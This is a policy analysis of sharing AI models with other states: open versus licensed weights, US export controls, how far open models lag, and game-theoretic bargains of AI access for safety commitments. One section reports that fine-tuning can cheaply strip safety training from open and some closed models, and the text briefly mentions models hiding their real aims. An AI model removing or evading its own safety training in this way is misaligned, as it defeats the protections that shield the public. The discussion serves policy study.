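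A lock on weights also has to work every time, because once someone extracts the weights from one chip, the locks on all the others no longer protect anything. By contrast, someone who defeats the location check on one chip hides only that chip from the supplier. The recipient may be a state with good laboratories and years to spend on extracting the weights.

### Licensed and open weights

Under an ordinary licence, the recipient gets a usable copy of the weights and promises, for example, not to pass it on or use it for weapons. The supplier cannot see whether the recipient keeps the promise. It could mark each customer's copy slightly differently to trace leaks, though skilled users can often remove such marks. If it finds a breach, it can sue a company with assets in a friendly country. Suing a foreign government is much less promising, so the supplier's main threat is to withhold the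 next version.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly does not know who has copies. Some open models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but the developer can hardly enforce it against users it cannot identify.

In return, users get a model that nobody can take away. They can run it privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal because the model runs on the phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

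The last chance to impose a condition on an open model is before its release, and the United States has not used it. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House asked AI companies in August 2026 to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cybersecurity and cyberattack abilities for testing before release. The request excludes American open-weight models, at least until one of them makes a leap in ability.

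This seems backwards, since a company can repair or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. Officials may expect tests of the stronger closed models to warn them of what open models will soon be able to do, but a warning would not give them a way to delay the danger.

### Does safety training survive?

A supplier might share weights on condition that the recipient keeps the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Current evidence suggests this condition would be very weak. AISI finds that anyone with the weights can often undo such training easily. Gomes cites experiments in which a small amount of further training, costing less than a dollar, weakened it. Gomes also cites a 2025 AISI finding that protections against such tampering remained inadequate.

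Some open models have little safety training to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on how GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The model refused none of the cyberattack tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

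Developers can still take precautions before release, in how they train and test a model and in who receives it first. AISI thinks combining these precautions could reduce the risk considerably, but that none guarantees safety.

### The American control on weights

The United States briefly had a legal category for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS excluded smaller models because they were already stored worldwide, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

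Officials would have refused licences by default for any destination outside the 18 allies. The control also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American export rules. BIS warned American cloud companies that if a foreign company's American subsidiary trained such a model on rented chips, the weights might well end up with the parent company.

BIS put no new limits on hosted access. A bank in Kenya could therefore have used a model whose weights it had almost no chance of receiving.

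BIS exempted open weights because it knew of no open model trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups were using open models to study safety and defences against cyberattack, and small companies had built many of the best translation programs on them. BIS said that its judgement applied only to the situation at the time and that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

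To avoid putting closed developers at a disadvantage, BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal it. Each stronger open release from any country, including China, would therefore have raised the capability level at which the American controls began.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed this category in November 2026 without ever having enforced it. The remaining limits are indirect, such as a limit on sharing models trained with chips licensed for China. In the summer of 2026, the US government considered banning Chinese open-weight models but did not do so. According to Zhou, it has turned instead to limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

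### How far behind are open models?

A recipient has less reason to accept conditions if it can download a model nearly as good as the one on offer. The newest estimates of how far downloadable models lag are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, which presents cybersecurity results from the research group Epoch AI.

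| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

Raschka measures how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

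The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap. AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed, since AISI measured six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. None of these estimates includes closed models that companies have built but not released.

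Suppose a supplier state offers a ministry its best closed model in return for regular audits, and the ministry refuses. If the recent pattern continues, the ministry will be able to download a model about as good in three to ten months, so the supplier can offer only a head start of that length.

A delay of a few months hardly matters for tutoring, translation or processing tax forms, and few governments would accept intrusive conditions to avoid it. It matters much more in cybersecurity. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A supplier therefore has more leverage over security agencies and armies than over civilian ministries that would use AI for ordinary services.

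Each better closed model renews the supplier's leverage by giving it something new to withhold. But that leverage depends on what competitors publish. By Raschka's figures, if Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open model would have been about six months behind closed models instead of three.

Conditions on chips can still provide some leverage over someone who downloads the weights freely, because large open models need many chips. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. An H200 chip holds 0.141 terabytes, so a user would need 16 of them just to load the model. Conditions on chips do little about smaller models, many of which run on ordinary computers.

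### Does restricting weights backfire?

Gomes argues that restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative can make the world less safe, because users move to models and suppliers that nobody oversees.

His argument starts from the fact that most countries cannot train a leading model. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. For many countries that can't train their own, downloading weights is one of the few ways to get a model that no foreign company can switch off. This premise is well supported, and it shows that restricting downloads would disadvantage these countries and treat them unfairly, though not that it would be unsafe.

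The evidence that users would move to unsupervised models is weaker. Gomes cites chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but they don't involve a ban on sharing weights. The American control on weights never took effect, so it provides no evidence.

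The effect of restrictions also depends on what users would switch from and to. Someone who downloads a Chinese open model because no American one is available is still using a model that nobody supervises. The Chinese model may have less safety training, but the user could have removed the American model's safety training anyway. Someone who switches to hosted access comes under more supervision. The shift Gomes fears would come mainly from restrictions on hosted services, which could push customers towards open weights.

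American companies have made a commercial version of his argument. In an open letter of July 2026, they warned that restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. That would affect American influence and sales. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

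Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness as open ones. Researchers weakened the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by customising it through the company's own service. He is right that keeping weights secret does not solve the problem, but the provider of such a service can check the training data, reject the job and shut down the altered model. None of this is possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

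He proposes instead to build safeguards into chips, so that weights could circulate widely while the hardware enforced a few rules. He admits that chips already in use would keep running for years without these safeguards. One of his proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved machines and prevent unauthorised copying, so even under his plan those models would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

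The case for restriction is that release is permanent. If withheld weights turn out to be harmless, users lose some months of benefit and the developer can still publish later, but nobody can undo the release of weights that turn out to be dangerous.

The question became more pressing in October 2026, when a wave of critical software flaws became public. Lambert (2026) then reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures alone do not show that open models made matters worse, because closed models can find such flaws too.

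Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Withholding a model achieves almost nothing if a stronger one can already be downloaded, and it denies poorer countries a useful tool, so Gomes's conclusion is sound for such models.

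The case for restriction is stronger for the newest closed models. Developers could withhold the weights until defenders have had time to prepare, and publish them once open models have caught up. BIS's moving threshold would have worked roughly this way. The length of the delay would depend on which capable developer was willing to publish comparable weights soonest, which at the end of 2026 is probably a Chinese company outside American control.

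## Would a bargain of AI access for safety commitments hold?

A bargain of AI access for safety commitments would probably hold only if a recipient that broke its promises lost most of the benefit. That is realistic for hosted access and for regular deliveries of new chips, but not for model weights, because the recipient would still have a copy.

Suppliers can also break their commitments, and a recipient that depends on a foreign company's servers can do little about it. It is also unclear who would sign. Many developing states want more access to AI and a role in writing the rules, but they can already download Chinese models without accepting inspection.

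### What the proposals would exchange

Researchers have proposed several such bargains, but none is in force. In one of the most detailed, the main reward is access to markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each country would write the organisation's minimum standards into its own law. Certified countries would then refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

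Certified countries would turn away a medical scanner if its software was trained in an uncertified country, even if the scanner was assembled in a certified one. Customs officers would find this rule hard to apply because they can't see where software was trained.

Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter option that would make these trade limits a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to leave punishing a violator to others, but under this rule a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. The founding countries would need more political will to start such a scheme, though, and if one large market left, the others might drop the rule too.

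The standards could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would send its regulator the training plan in advance, and the model would undergo a risk assessment before release. No American condition on chip exports currently requires anything similar.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers recipients more. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, keep chips and large amounts of cloud computing from non-members, and share the benefits of their AI with poorer members. Those benefits could include subsidised use of models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe thinks recipients should say which of these they want.

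*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) examines four institutions: national regulation, an international agency like the IAEA, a chip treaty modelled on the NPT, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models. Together, the agency and the treaty would create a bargain in which only countries that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of the latest chips. Belfield expects this to give suppliers lasting influence, since chips go out of date within a few years and a country can't usefully stockpile them.

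*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares sharing the inputs to AI, such as computing power and training, with sharing finished models or money, but does not propose a single scheme. It notes that a supplier could make any of these forms of sharing conditional on safety rules.

| Proposal | What recipients get | What they promise | Who checks | Who may join |
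|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Access to markets and chips | Licensing of advanced AI; perhaps trade limits on uncertified countries | National regulators check companies; the organisation checks countries | Any country that meets the standards |
| O'Keefe | Use of models, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety regulation; keeping high-risk AI from outsiders | The organisation's experts, other members, powerful members' own agencies | Most states that accept the terms |
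| Belfield | The latest chips; help with research | Safety standards for large training runs; tracking of chips | An international agency | Probably American allies first |
| Dennis and colleagues | Inputs, models or money | Safety rules, if the supplier asks for them | Depends on the scheme | Mainly low- and middle-income countries |

The disagreement over who should check AI companies comes from a fear of spying. Inspectors might take a leading company's secrets back to their own countries, and Trager and colleagues mention a belief that states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They would therefore have national regulators check companies. Belfield wants an international agency to check companies and data centres, starting with documents the companies have published. He points out that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement came about thirteen years after the agency was founded.

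National regulators are a weak check on AI that their own government develops, just as they are on its nuclear weapons plans. O'Keefe admits that his plan works best if private companies develop most of the AI and governments regulate them in good faith.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, paid for by new funds set up through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. One of its models is the Global Environment Facility, which is not an encouraging example because little of its money has reached biosafety.

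Gomes describes a middle course in which governments restrict model weights but offer subsidised cloud services that auditors can monitor. He expects this to keep more users where someone can see what they are doing. He would put his own plan for safeguards built into chips under an international body similar to the IAEA.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China agree to limit the most advanced AI and press other states to join them. These great powers would have little material reason to comply, so the main restraint would be the damage to their reputation if they cheated.

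### Why a leader would share and a laggard would stop

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a country ahead in AI would give technology to a rival, and when the rival would accept it and stop competing.

In the model, two countries race over an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, each country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. A discovery brings in income every round, and brings in more while the rival lacks it. Any discovery may also be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later round. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries. At the end of each round, the leading country can give its rival some of its extra knowledge.

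Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to make the breakthrough first. There are also fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

A simplified version shows why the pact depends on the size of the gap. Let *S* be the difference in payoff between winning and losing the race, and *p* the laggard's chance of winning if it races. Let *L* be the laggard's gain from the pact in free knowledge, saved research costs and fewer accidents. Let *C* be the leader's net loss from sharing, after counting the benefit of avoided accidents.

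- The laggard gives up a chance worth *pS* in return for *L*, so it keeps to the pact if *p* ≤ *L*/*S*.
- The leader pays *C* to remove a danger worth *pS*, so it keeps to the pact if *p* ≥ *C*/*S*.

Both sides comply only if *C*/*S* ≤ *p* ≤ *L*/*S*, where *p* is the laggard's chance of winning. If *S* is 100, *L* is 20 and *C* is 10, *p* must be between 10% and 20%. Suppose the laggard's chance is 30% when it is one discovery behind, 15% when it is two behind and 7% when it is three behind. The pact then works only when the laggard is two behind. At one behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three behind, it is too weak to worry the leader, so the leader stops sharing.

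Stafford and Trager find the same pattern, which they call the Goldilocks effect, in their full model with one set of parameter values. The laggard breaks the pact when the gap is one, both countries keep it when the gap is two, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more.

Higher stakes can make the pact possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss from 4 to 1 per round and left everything else the same, the pact failed at every gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would have complied, but the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share. In the simplified version of the model, if the stakes were 20 instead of 100, the pact would require the laggard to have at least a 50% chance of winning, which is hardly possible for a country that is behind.

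The result also depends on how much ordinary discoveries earn. If they earn little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. If they earn a great deal, each side gains too much by going alone for a pact to hold, whatever the gap between them. That is discouraging for the United States and China, since ordinary AI products already bring in large sums. A more definite conclusion is hard to draw because nobody knows how to convert the gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI systems into the units used in the theoretical model.

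Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a real case of such a pact. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. The promises of civilian technology came after other states objected, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade. Stafford and Trager cite Swango's objection that the United States did not commit itself to helping anyone when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some states outside it. They answer that the promise of technology was still essential to winning over the states that had objected, whatever American officials intended.

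### Secret research and rented models

The pact does not always need good inspection. Stafford and Trager considered a laggard that could do research in secret, and found cases in which it still preferred not to. Secret research costs money and an accident could expose it, so it isn't worthwhile if the breakthrough is probably a long way off.

They also let the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard then can't tell whether it is getting its share, so the leader has to hand over something at fixed intervals. This can work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over when the date comes, and the pact then collapses because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

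Paying the laggard in money is in some cases less reliable than sharing technology. The leader keeps all its discoveries, so the gap grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race.

Stafford and Trager mention in passing that the leader could instead let the laggard use its technology over a network. Hosted access should have the same weakness as money, because the laggard learns much less from using a model than from building one. The laggard therefore has the least assurance that the leader will keep its word under hosted access, even though this method gives the leader the most control.

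Dennis and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that technology which narrows the gap may persuade a laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader prevents this by sharing only older discoveries, and only as fast as new ones arrive. That would be difficult to arrange with real research.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

Most countries that want AI are not competing to lead in it. A health ministry that receives a model in return for safety commitments has the simpler choice of whether to keep them.

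Let *B* be its yearly benefit from complying, *D* its gain in the year of a breach, and *P* its yearly benefit after that year. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight it gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 90 now.

Complying every year is worth *B* + δ*B* + δ²*B* and so on, which adds up to *B*/(1 − δ). A breach is worth *D* now and *P* in every later year, or *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The ministry complies if

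*B*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *B*)/(*D* − *P*).

Suppose complying is worth 10 a year to the ministry and a breach brings in 25, perhaps because another government pays for a forbidden copy of the model. Whether the bargain holds then depends on what the ministry would have left after a breach.

| After the breach | *P* | Discount factor needed | Same as a yearly discount rate of at most |
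|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier ends hosted access | 2 | 0.65 | 53% |
| The ministry keeps the weights, which hold their value | 9 | 0.94 | 7% |
| The ministry keeps the weights, which lose half their value each year | 9, then 4.5, 2.25 and so on | 0.71 | 40% |

Even a fairly impatient government will comply if a breach ends its access. But if it can keep useful model weights after a breach, it will comply only if it cares about later years almost as much as the current one. A government that may lose the next election often doesn't care that much about later years.

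The third row shows how quickly AI progress can restore the supplier's influence. If old weights soon lose their value, the ministry has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the supplier and get the next version. The same applies to chips, and Belfield relies on this. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a recipient leave the agreement and keep its chips and weights, which is the danger in the second row.

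Slow enforcement makes a breach more attractive. If the supplier takes two years to notice and respond, the ministry collects *D* twice. The discount factor the ministry needs for compliance to be worthwhile rises from 0.65 to 0.81 if it would lose access after a breach, and from 0.94 to 0.97 if it would keep weights that hold their value.

An unreliable supplier has a similar effect. If the ministry sees only a 90% chance each year that the supplier will keep delivering, and would otherwise be left with *P*, it multiplies its discount factor by 0.9. A patient ministry's factor of 0.95 then falls to about 0.86. That is high enough to sustain compliance if a breach would end the ministry's access, but not if the ministry would keep model weights that stay useful. A supplier that threatens to cut off access in a trade dispute therefore weakens its partner's reasons to follow the safety rules.

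Dennis and colleagues warn that states that control AI could use it to extract political concessions, as some oil producers have done with oil. A country that has planned around promised help may be worse off after losing it than if nobody had offered. Conditions can also prevent a recipient from becoming independent, for instance by forbidding it to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, carried intellectual-property clauses that stopped recipients from adapting what they received.

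A fixed end date causes another problem. In the final year, the recipient has no future benefits to lose, so it takes *D*. A supplier that expects this will not deliver in that year, which removes the recipient's reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* explains that most such agreements are proposed as temporary, because permanent limits would also give up AI's benefits. The game is a reason to tie the end to an event that nobody can date in advance, such as a solution to a safety problem.

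### Who would join?

Before the bargain can hold, countries have to want to join it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and finds that researchers see shared technology as a way to attract states that are not leaders in AI. How well this works depends on what those states can get without signing.

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative to signing. If membership is worth 10 a year to a country and a downloaded model is worth 9, the country gains only 1 by signing, and the burden of a few demanding audits could easily outweigh that. By December 2026 the best open models were about three months behind the best public closed ones. Running a model has also become much cheaper. Gomes cites a Stanford report which found that the cost of running one at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

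Countries need chips to run downloaded model weights, and many have few. Offering computing capacity is therefore likely to attract more members than offering models. It also suits suppliers better, because they can end a cloud contract.

China offers another alternative. Dennis and colleagues report that its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a basic principle and promises poorer countries help with AI infrastructure. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. O'Keefe had expected an American-led scheme to face competition from Chinese aid with fewer conditions. In 2024, the United States announced its own partnership, with $100 million for training and access to AI in developing countries, which is little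 compared with the cost of data centres.

Having several suppliers to choose from gives recipients a better bargaining position, but it makes it harder for any one supplier to insist on safety. Nuclear exporters tried to solve this problem by agreeing on common terms. A similar agreement on AI that excluded China would leave out the main source of advanced open models.

Developing states' statements at the United Nations suggest that many would consider a bargain if they could help write it. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the end of September, describes calls for a larger role in making the rules. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) found that governments also asked for more AI capacity and for safety measures that do not widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

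Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI. These statements were made in speeches, and a government can ask for a convention without intending to let inspectors into its data centres. Still, Pakistan's position shows that a state can support slower AI development while objecting to who controls the pace.

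The United Nations now has a place to discuss such terms, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In early 2025, when the dialogue was still being planned, Dennis and colleagues suggested that it might work out how to share the benefits of AI. It opened on 6 July 2026 with governments, companies and researchers taking part (Davison 2026, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*). However, it is a forum for discussion, and companies in a few countries own the chips and models.

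The proposals differ in how much say they would give recipients. Trager and colleagues would give states without leading AI companies seats on the organisation's board. O'Keefe wants recipients to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. Belfield's agency would probably start among American allies, so later members would have to accept rules that others had written. In the older regimes, such exclusion caused lasting resentment. Belfield expects complaints of unfairness, for example from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

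Trager and colleagues admit that even the great powers would find it hard to agree on who controls the organisation. All the recognised nuclear powers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, which made the IAEA easier to run. They have no such common interest in AI. Trager and colleagues therefore consider a non-profit body or a partnership with companies as alternatives to a UN agency.

China would be the hardest country to bring in. It has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it is unlikely to accept the role of laggard in Stafford and Trager's pact. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, summarised by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only once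 each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as in their own interest.

### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Rivals could make a smaller agreement to share safety solutions, because each gains if the other's AI stays under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this gives every state a reason to pass on solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. It compares this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization.

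The nuclear record suggests that such sharing works better for simple techniques than for complex ones. Ding (2024), whose study Hatz summarises, compared cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. He found that the outcome depended on the technology's complexity and on how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers from both sides have to work closely together to pass on a complex technique, and each side risks revealing secrets. For example, a government can explain the idea of a coded lock in a conversation, but it can hardly help install one on another country's warhead without learning how that warhead works.

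AI safety techniques probably differ in the same way. A developer can describe in a document how it tests whether a model helps users make a biological weapon. But checking whether a rival's model is hiding its real aims may require access to its weights, which companies guard closely. The rival would also learn which faults the testers know how to find.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. It also suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. On Ding's evidence, those experts should begin with test methods and accident reports, and put off anything that requires access to each other's models until they have worked together for some time.
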